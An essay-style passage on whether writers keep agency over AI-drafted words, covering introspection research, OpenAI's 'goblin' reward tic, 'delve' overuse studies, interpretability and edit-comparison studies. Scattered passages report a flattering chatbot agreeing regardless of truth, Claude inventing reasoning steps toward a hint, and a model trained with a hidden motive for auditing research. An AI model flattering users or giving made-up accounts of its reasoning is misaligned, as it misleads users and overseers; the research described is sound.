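Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose to study situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that people report causes correctly when the causes are conspicuous and plausible. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts their view with that of Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 defended self-reports as a rich source of data about thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that the stocking study shows ignorance only of the causes.

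A writer who hesitates between "gamble" and "reform" may report her hesitation and what she weighed quite accurately, but she can't report why those two words came to mind and "experiment" did not. She can weigh a word that a model retrieved in the same way as one she thought of herself.

Nobody can inspect how people select their words when they talk, yet hardly anyone thinks that people lack agency when they do. So the fact that a model's selection process is hidden isn't enough to show that writers lose agency when it picks their words. A critic would have to find a relevant difference between the two processes.

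### Whose hidden process it is

A speaker cannot see how her mind picks words, but the process is her own, unlike a language model's. It responds to her reasons, she does not share it with a billion other people, and no company can adjust it. Each of these differences matters to some degree, but they do not all concern the same kind of control.

The point about reasons is the strongest of these. In the psycholinguists' account, a speaker starts with a message and retrieves words to express it, so she can check the words against the message. If she says "rats" when she meant "cats", she can hear the mistake. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots generally have no such message to put into words. Preference training scores whole texts, not the propositions they express, and may favour certain words regardless of what they would mean in context. Their example is a flattering chatbot that starts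 with "Yes" whichever of two answers is right, even when this means agreeing with an option the user had rejected.

How much agency a user keeps depends partly on how much she had decided before she asked the model to write. If she tells it that the new policy is a modest change from last year's, she will notice when the draft calls the policy a gamble. If she asks only for "a memo about the new policy", she may not have a view yet, and her first opinion of the policy may come from the draft.

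A writer learns nearly all of her vocabulary from other people, so it is less clear what makes it her own. In *The question of AI authorship*, Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026) recall that the novelist Italo Calvino described writers in 1967 as machines that rearrange existing words and conventions, and that the critic Roland Barthes thought of texts as made of "quotations without inverted commas". Perhaps her vocabulary is hers because it grew out of her own reading and conversations and keeps changing with them. If a friend winces at "gamble", she may hesitate before using the word again, whereas the model's weights normally don't change when she deletes it from a draft.

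Opacity in a writing tool also matters more when the tool contributes words. *The Writer In-between* (Yaghoobian, 2025) describes the philosopher Jacques Derrida's unease about the "internal demon" of his Mac, whose workings he could not follow. But the Mac displayed what he had typed, so he could know the words were his without understanding how it worked.

Sharing the process with a billion people doesn't affect whether any one writer has chosen her words, but it has a large effect on their combined writing. Suppose that 10,000 writers each have their own slant when choosing between a favourable word and a neutral one. Some pick the favourable word 40 per cent of the time and others 60 per cent, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their slants are independent, the standard deviation of the group's average is 10 ÷ √10,000, or 0.1 of a point, so the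 group will almost certainly be within half a point of even. If they all adopt a tool that picks the favourable word 60 per cent of the time, the group's average moves to 60. Real writers copy one another, so their slants never cancel out this completely, but when everyone uses the same tool, they don't cancel out at all.

Outside interests have always tried to influence people's vocabularies too. A detergent company, for example, might want everyone who thinks of the ocean to think of Tide. But an advertiser has to work through each person's memory and compete with everyone else trying to influence it. A model provider can change the wording of millions of drafts by editing a system prompt, which xAI did for Grok several times in one week.

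"Control over language" can mean a writer's control over her memo or a population's control over how it talks. When many writers share a model that can be adjusted, the population's control is threatened even if every writer keeps control over her own text.

### Control over meaning

Herman Cappelen argued in *Fixing Language* (2018) that the meanings of words depend largely on facts outside any speaker's head, such as a word's history and how experts use it. He also argued that the processes that change meanings are mostly inscrutable and beyond anyone's control. If he is right, writers have little control over what their words mean even without a language model, because they already depend on an opaque process to give those words their meanings.

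Stone and Stojnić give simpler cases. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She loses the point because her sentence is about rats and is therefore false. A doctor sends a nurse a message he had meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then carries out a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. A sentence can mean something different from what its speaker had in mind, and other people may reasonably act on what the sentence means.

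Whether a chatbot's sentences say anything at all is a matter of dispute. Stone and Stojnić set out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbot sentences are meaningful.
2. A sentence is meaningful only if whoever produced it had a communicative intention, roughly an intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that intention.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

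Emily Bender and her colleagues, who described language models as "stochastic parrots", reject the first claim and regard the apparent meaning as an illusion that readers create. Cappelen, now writing with Josh Dever, rejects the third, and they hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as for machines. They think a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that selected it connects in the right way to the word's history of use. During training, a model separates the "racket" that appears near "tennis" and "serve" from the one that appears near "din" and "banging", and they think this is enough for its output to be English. They treat whether the chatbot itself means what its sentences mean as a separate question.

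A writer who adopts a draft does not need to wait for this dispute to be settled, because on either view the memo describes the policy as a gamble once it is sent. The two sides disagree about when it acquired that meaning. For Stone and Stojnić, it had that meaning before the writer read it, while for Bender and her colleagues, it had no meaning until someone sent it to tell the writer's colleagues something. The dispute matters more for text that nobody adopts, such as an automatic reply that no person has read.

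A writer cannot make "gamble" mean "change" by intending it to, because other people have settled what those words mean. Her control lies in choosing between words, and drafting tools take over that choice. The fact that writers don't set the meanings of words is therefore a weak defense of these tools.

Populations change the meanings of words, usually without anyone being in charge. Birhane and McGann discuss "algospeak", the substitutes that people invent to get past automated filters on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". The filters made a word hard to use, and communities settled on another because they wanted to keep talking about death. This suggests that people can keep control of their language under pressure from software, at least when they notice the pressure, but they would not notice a model's mild preference for a word like "reform".

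### Borrowed words

People put their names to other people's words long before language models existed. When a minister delivers a speech that an adviser wrote, the public treats it as hers. People treat AI ghostwriting somewhat differently. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study whose participants were more willing to credit human ghostwriters than AI. *I, Robot?* (2025), which concerns devices for people who communicate through technology instead of speech, cites a finding by Draxler and colleagues that people often do not feel they own AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. These findings concern credit and feelings of ownership, which are not reliable guides to agency. How much a minister feels she owns a speech may not reflect how carefully she reviewed it.

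For Srivastava, the deeper difference is that ghostwritten text still came from a coherent mind. That explains why an audience could assume that somebody had thought about the speech, but not why the speech counts as the minister's, since that mind was her adviser's. Her claim to the speech has to rest on what she did, such as briefing him, reading his draft and agreeing to stand behind it, and she could do all of this with a model. With a model, though, she loses the chance to ask why he wrote "gamble" and get an answer from someone who had a reason and whose job depends on having had a good one.

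An author whose novel is translated into Korean, a language she does not know, has chosen her translator but none of the Korean words. She relies on the translator's competence and on having someone to blame for mistakes. She has much more control over an editor's changes, because an editor who changes "gamble" to "reform" normally shows her the change and lets her reverse it.

A person who writes "I am sorry for your loss" is using a stock phrase she did not compose, very likely without considering another. She can still mean it completely, because she knows what it says and how it will sound, and she could have left it out.

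Publishers already apply a rule like this. Duman and colleagues describe a consensus that a language model cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, while the person who puts her name on the work owns it and is accountable for it.

### When adopted words are a writer's own

The comparisons suggest that a person's agency depends less on where her words come from than on whether she can judge them, can refuse them, and has to answer for them afterwards.

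A writer who can't read Korean cannot judge the Korean translation of her work. A person who uses a model to write in her second language has a milder form of the same problem if she cannot tell how "gamble" differs from "venture". Even fluent readers can misjudge how a passage affects them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in some cases leaving out a passage about a baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the passage, 86 per cent said that it had increased the extract's emotional impact, but it made no detectable difference to the impact that students reported. Most writers can judge what a text says but are much less able to judge how a particular phrase affects its readers, whether they or a model wrote it.

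A hostage who reads out a statement may understand every word, but the words are not hers because she cannot refuse them. Ordinary pressure makes refusal harder to varying degrees. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It also offered to draft the covering letter, which she had not asked for but could easily decline. An employee with forty suggested replies has to do extra work to use her own words. Someone who speaks through an assistive device may have to spell out an alternative letter by letter while everyone waits.

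A writer is responsible for a memo's wording if she can answer for it. Liability is different, because an employer can hold her liable for a memo she never opened, and that doesn't make the wording hers. Suppose a colleague asks why the memo calls the policy a gamble. She has adopted the word if she answers "Nobody has tried it on this scale", but not if she answers "That's what the software wrote". A sceptic might object, citing Nisbett and Wilson, that she made up her reason afterwards. She may well have, but her colleague was asking whether the word is justified, not how it came to be there. People give the same kind of defence for words that simply came to them.

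Software can make it easier or harder for writers to keep their agency. *Who Owns the Text?* presents and evaluates an editor for professional writing, and finds that AI help could maintain quality while weakening writers' sense of authorship. It recommends that tools offer help only on request, so that refusal is the default, and keep suggestions small, so that they are easier to judge. Tools should also show where a suggestion came from when the writer is deciding whether to accept it. Srivastava goes further and proposes "proof-of-interaction", in which a person signs off on AI-generated text and a cryptographic record shows that they took part in making it. This would give readers someone to hold to account, but it could not show that the person had thought about the words, and Srivastava concedes that people could fake the edits.

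A writer can meet these conditions for every memo she sends and still not meet them for her tool's tendencies, which she can't see in any single memo. She can refuse a slant only by giving up the tool or reworking sentences that look good to her. She could defend each use of "reform" and still reasonably say that she did not choose the pattern.

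## What engineers can and cannot explain about a model's word choice

According to Premise 3, the company's engineers cannot fully explain a tool's tendencies to a writer who cannot explain them herself, but the premise treats several kinds of explanation as one. An engineer might explain what the model calculated when it produced "gamble", what one part of the network contributed, or why training made the model favour the word. The engineer might also predict whether "gamble" will appear in the next memo. Engineers know the calculation completely, but they can answer the other questions only in part or in some cases.

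### The calculation and the next memo

An engineer who has a model's weights can rerun it on the same text, record every number it computes and see exactly how "gamble" got its score. But the record is billions of unlabeled numbers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an Anthropic article about its research on Claude, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

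Even with the weights, the engineer cannot predict a memo's wording without running the model, and a second run may produce a different word because of sampling. She can predict word frequencies across many memos much better. If "gamble" has a probability of 0.12 at a given point in the text, it will appear there in about 120 of 1,000 drafts, with a 95 per cent chance that the number is between 100 and 140. This forecast holds only while the weights, the system prompt and the users' requests stay much the same.

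### How OpenAI traced its goblins

Companies can sometimes explain why a model has a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models behind ChatGPT, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

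Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the cause. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy answers made up only 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The prompt explained only part of this, so staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare training answers that used creature words with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, a reward for the Nerdy style had unintentionally given higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

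OpenAI applied the reward only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. The company attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which makes the word more likely still. In the training examples for GPT-5.5, staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

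OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt to suppress them.

So engineers can trace a word to a cause, and premise 3 is false if it means that they never can. But OpenAI doesn't explain why a reward for playfulness favoured goblins in particular. It also learned about the habit only after release, from complaints and a researcher who happened to notice an odd word, rather than from a failed test.

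A less comical tendency would be harder to notice. Mentions of goblins nearly tripled, but a tool that chose "reform" 60 per cent of the time instead of 50 would use it only a fifth more often, and the word would not seem strange. The company could look for that slant by the same method, but only if somebody thought to check the word.

In November, OpenAI measured a rise in mentions of goblins that it could not explain until months later. This matters for consent because OpenAI could have told users about the effect before it knew the cause.

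### The search for the source of "delve"

Researchers outside the companies lack the reward scores and the training data, a problem Juzek and Ward (2024) described in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. They identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human authors did. They then tested several possible causes.

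One theory about why ChatGPT overuses certain words was that it reproduced the frequencies in its training data. Researchers could not see those data, but the words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and research abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Another theory was that the words came from varieties of English that the human raters spoke, such as Nigerian English. A comparison of varieties did not support this theory.

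To test whether the model's architecture was responsible, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The versions share an architecture, but only the chat version has had fine-tuning and preference training. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones were to each version, with a lower score meaning more predictable text. The base version scored 1.62 for the human text and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. The chat version scored 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's wording was noticeably more predictable to it. This points to the later stages of training, although something other than the 21 words could have caused the difference. The result doesn't completely rule out the other explanations, and Juzek and Ward still suspected that model design and training data played some part.

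They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also seemed to dislike abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), produced better evidence by comparing the base version of a small Llama 3.2 model with its "Instruct" version, which has had preference training. Both versions continued nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

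Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words the Instruct version favoured. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. In 52.4 per cent of them, the participant preferred the abstract with more of these words.

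A preference this slight can still have a substantial effect. Meta trained Llama 3 with a method called direct preference optimisation. In the ideal case, this method changes the odds of one text over another as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.524 ÷ 0.476)^(1/β)

The setting β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. If β is 0.1, raters who are almost indifferent between two abstracts could still multiply the odds of the model choosing the wordier style over the other by about 2.6, even if none of them were aware of a preference.

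That factor is still far too small to explain the more than eightyfold rise in "nuanced". Participants also seemed to dislike the word, perhaps because it stood out. Only 46.6 per cent of ratings favoured the word-heavy abstract when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward had removed the best-known "AI words" from the abstracts, so the experiment did not test "delve". The results show that preference training could well contribute to the overuse of such words, at least in this model, but not that this training accounts for all of the overuse.

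Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, though they have not tested this. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends their reasoning to sentence patterns, arguing that if preference training can lead a model to overuse a word, it can do the same with a construction such as the emphatic correction ("This is not a reform, it is a gamble"). It also suggests that marketing copy and motivational posts in web training data may contribute, but nobody has measured how much.

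OpenAI could compare the reward scores directly and found its answer within months. Juzek and Ward needed two studies to reach a probable answer for one small model. Much of the difference is because companies do not publish their preference data or say who the raters were.

### Looking inside a model for one word

Knowing why a model has a habit of using a word doesn't explain why it used that word in a particular answer. Someone who receives an answer that mentions a goblin can't tell whether the mention came from the Nerdy reward or from a question about folklore. To explain a single use, researchers have to examine the computation that produced it, which is the aim of the field of interpretability.

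*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The network's basic units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often match recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced one another in producing a particular word, then checked the result by suppressing or adding those features in the original model.

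In the researchers' best-known example, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added "green", it ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the word they had added in 70 per cent of cases.

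The "rabbit" features also raised the chance of the earlier word "like", which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit. This explains a word choice, because part of the reason for "like" was a noun that came later in the line. Anthropic says its researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Even in their successful examples, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours.

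Researchers later looked for the same mechanism in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of rhyme planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that altering rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in larger models (8 to 14 billion weights).

Ma and Rui (2026) showed in *Where's the Plan?* that a model can contain information about a coming rhyme without using it. In the larger models of three families, they could read information about the rhyme from the internal state at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme, Google's Gemma-3-27B switched its rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line. A researcher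 who had only read the state at the line break in those models would have explained the rhyme incorrectly.

Ma and Rui also tried to predict words in ordinary text from the model's internal state. Eight tokens ahead, their predictions were no better than guesses based only on how common each word was. A memo is much more like ordinary text than like a couplet, so there may be no advance plan for "gamble" that researchers could find.

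Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns a model's internal state into readable text. One copy of the model describes the state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the descriptions included "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

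Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the method uncovered the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools. The method's descriptions can be false, and sometimes mention details that the original text did not contain. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

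### How much of a network researchers can read

Some researchers now think that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the units he examined in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and people do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

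Two studies from November 2026 support parts of Cammarata's case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are predictable and that people can describe them concisely. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent confirmation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they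 sampled.

Other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. By the same account, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks more than 99.99 per cent of what happens inside the leading models is still unexplained. There is also a commercial interest, since Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

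Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent and Hilton's, which leaves less than 0.01 per cent explained, probably differ so widely because they measure different things. Explaining a model's word choice requires knowing how its neurons combine to score each word. A researcher could label nearly every neuron in a network and still be unable to say how thousands of them combined to give "change" a score of 2.0 and "gamble" 0.5.

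### Meaning and surface patterns

An explanation could uncover different kinds of reasons for a word choice. A model might produce "gamble" because of what the memo says, or because the word often appears near others in the text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tried to separate these influences in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026). They described the rules of invented languages to several models without giving example sentences. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so familiar word patterns often led away from the right answer.

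In all three kinds of task, the models' answers moved in the direction the rules required, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. Some models did much better than others. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can use abstract meaning, but not that models understand language as people do. The researchers also find that surface plausibility strongly constrains what the models write.

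*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' internal states distinguish a true paraphrase from a sentence that merely shares many of the same words. The states did so more reliably only in the later layers of the network, and further training after pretraining did not eliminate the confusion between shared words and shared meaning.

Both influences could affect the same memo. If the writer's notes call the new policy "a safe bet", the model may represent her meaning well enough to describe the policy as low-risk, while the word "bet" also makes "gamble" more likely. These experiments show that both influences exist, but they can't show which one produced a particular word.

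### Asking the model why

If the writer asked the chatbot why it chose "gamble", its answer would be weak evidence of how it chose the word, even though the chatbot would probably give a sensible reason, such as the uncertainty of the outcome.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain how it did so. The model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But when they traced the computation, they found that one part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people have written but learns to add by a separate process. Anthropic also found that when the model was given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards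 from the hint and made up steps that led to it.

A reward during training caused the goblins, and a user's conversation contains no record of that reward. Unless its developers had told it about the reward, a chatbot asked to explain the goblins could only have offered a plausible guess, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students explained naming Tide by saying it was the best-known detergent.

The chatbot's answer can still be useful. If it answers that nobody has tried the policy on this scale, the writer can check that claim and decide whether "gamble" is fair. She learns something about the policy this way, but not about the model's tendencies, so a provider cannot meet its duty of disclosure by letting users question the chatbot.

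### The dispute over the "black box"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. In *The Black Box Myth*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2025) accepts that the statement is accurate about the connections inside a network. But he objects that the industry uses the phrase "black box" much more widely, which makes its products seem mysterious and draws attention away from ordinary decisions. Companies choose the training data, the criteria for judging those data and the system prompt. They also decide whether to alter a user's text before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. They could publish all of this without understanding how the network works internally.

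The goblin case supports much of Salvaggio's argument, because the Nerdy prompt and its reward were both design choices. But the evidence on "delve" counts against Salvaggio's claim that whatever is most common in the training data is most common in the output. Juzek and Ward found the word far more often in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the kinds of text the model had probably learned from. Amodei's statement is too broad, because engineers have explained some habits well enough to remove their causes.

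Publishing the whole Nerdy prompt and a full description of the reward would not have warned users about the goblins, because neither contained any reason to expect them. OpenAI had written both, and it did not know what the reward favoured until its staff compared the scores.

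## Comparisons of text before and after a model edits it

OpenAI could measure its goblin problem by counting a word. Measuring whether an edit has changed what a text says is harder, because the number of words two texts share doesn't show whether they mean the same thing. Researchers have tried several methods, and how much change in meaning they report depends heavily on the method and on what they asked the model to do.

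### Essays revised by students and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers later gave the drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They tested five instructions, which they call general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion (writing the rest of an essay from its first paragraph) and expansion.

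The researchers measured meaning with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network calculates for a text, and the network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The researchers then reduced each list to the two dimensions along which the essays varied most, so they could draw an arrow on a map from each draft to its revision.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer and pointed mostly the same way, into an area of the map where none of the students' essays lay. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved them least, but all three moved them in a similar direction.

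Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so not all of this movement is a change in meaning. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives, while the students changed most word classes by less than 5 per cent. An essay without "I" and "my" may make the same argument in a stiffer voice. But the students also used personal experience as evidence, so an edit that removes an anecdote can remove part of the support for their argument.

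For vocabulary, the researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two texts. If *P*(*w*) and *Q*(*w*) are a word's share of the draft and of the revision, and *M*(*w*) is the average of the two, then:

divergence = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log₂[*P*(*w*) ÷ *M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂[*Q*(*w*) ÷ *M*(*w*)]

The result is 0 if both texts use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If a draft consisted of "change" three times and "gamble" once, a revision with "change" once and "gamble" three times would have a divergence of 0.19. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

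### Grammar corrections and "minimal" edits

The paper's most worrying claim is that models significantly alter an essay's meaning even when told only to correct its grammar. The detailed results support this less strongly than the summary suggests. On one embedding, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 when the models worked without the expert's comments. With the comments, the essays moved by up to 0.042, about three times as far. Those comments often asked for better claims or evidence, which conflicted with the instruction to fix only the grammar. Some of the extra movement may therefore come from the model following the expert's comments.

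The results for "minimal" edits are good evidence about what happens when someone asks for a rewrite, but weak evidence about light editing. The models were told to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which a human editor might also take as permission to recast every sentence. On a second embedding, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.051 when it corrected grammar and by 0.240 when it made minimal edits. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved them by 0.039 and 0.347. The minimal edits also replaced much of the vocabulary, with an average divergence of about 0.6.

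Even when the average change is small, a single essay can change seriously. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, editing for grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The student had doubted whether the cars were worth having, but the edited version assumes they will be once the practical problems are solved. The edited argument also makes little sense, because it gives drawbacks that do not outweigh the benefits as a reason to wait.

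The researchers write that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion in this way, but they base this on reading examples and give no rate. Their measures would be poor at finding such cases. "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" contain the same words, so the divergence between them is zero. Their embeddings would probably be close too, since both sentences use the same vocabulary to discuss the same subject. A careful reader is much better at finding these reversals. The student would have had a good chance of spotting the change before sending the essay to a newspaper, just as the memo's writer can spot "gamble".

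### A hundred writers with and without a chatbot

The same researchers also recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot running GPT-4o mini to use however they liked.

The researchers classed 28 of the 55 writers who used the model as lightly influenced, because these writers reported that it had produced less than 40 per cent of their text and their conversations with it confirmed this. The other 27 relied on it heavily. Twelve of the 55 refused to let the model generate any of the essay.

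Essays by heavy users were 68.9 per cent more likely to take a neutral position than those by the control group, according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify them. This is a relative increase. If 30 per cent of the control group's essays had been neutral, for example, the heavy users' figure would have been about 51 per cent.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone, and found writing about as hard. Light users' essays resembled the control group's, both in the writers' own ratings and on the map of embeddings. Asking a model for arguments or criticism seems to have affected the essays much less than letting it write.

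The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the heavy users selected themselves afterwards, so this comparison is not randomised. People with no firm opinion may be quicker to let the model write for them. Suppose 30 per cent of people would write a neutral essay unaided, which is about 16 of the 55. If 14 of those 16 were among the 27 heavy users, 52 per cent of the heavy users' essays would be neutral even if the model had not changed anyone's position. That gap would be slightly larger than the one the researchers found. Comparing all 55 with the control group would avoid this problem but would dilute any effect on the heavy users.

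The researchers conclude that the AI-generated essays fail to convey what their users really thought. But their questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to writing and AI, not to money and happiness, so they had no record of users' earlier opinions to compare with the essays. The finding about voice is better supported because the writers reported the loss themselves. It also makes it harder to treat satisfaction as a sign of consent, since these writers were satisfied with text that they noticed did not sound like them.

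### Reviews of scientific papers

People might take more care when their professional judgement is at stake. To test this, the researchers compared about 9,000 human-written reviews with about 9,000 AI-generated ones from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They included only papers that had received one of each. This rules out the possibility that AI-generated reviews give higher scores because they cover better papers.

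The paper's abstract states that the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, but its results section gives the averages as 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3. The conference's grades run from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so a difference of 0.3 is equivalent to raising about one AI-generated review in seven by one grade. The abstract's figure may reflect a mix-up, because Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) also reports a one-point gap at this conference, but between the scores of human-written and AI-generated papers.

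Other evidence supports the smaller number. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined 10,945 papers from the two previous years of the same conference, each with at least one AI-assisted review and one without detectable assistance. The AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper 0.24 points higher if people had written it and 0.34 points higher if it was AI-assisted. Most of the leniency went to weak papers. Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o were far more generous, by 1.6 points for human-written papers, and gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality.

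The AI-generated reviews at the 2026 conference also differed from human reviews in what they discussed. About 17 per cent of human reviews praised a paper's clarity, compared with 12 per cent of AI-generated ones, and 14 per cent criticised it, compared with 6 per cent. About 4 per cent of the AI-generated reviews mentioned reproducibility as a strength, more than twice the share of human reviews. The model's influence on which qualities count affects the scientists whose papers are reviewed, although they are not the ones using it.

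All of these results depend on software that estimates which reviews a model wrote. For the 2026 reviews, that software was a detector from the company Pangram. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that it flagged 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated. In a test on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged no human reviews as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector and so has an interest in its reputation. ICLR warned of possible false positives and said it would act only on concrete evidence from its senior reviewers.

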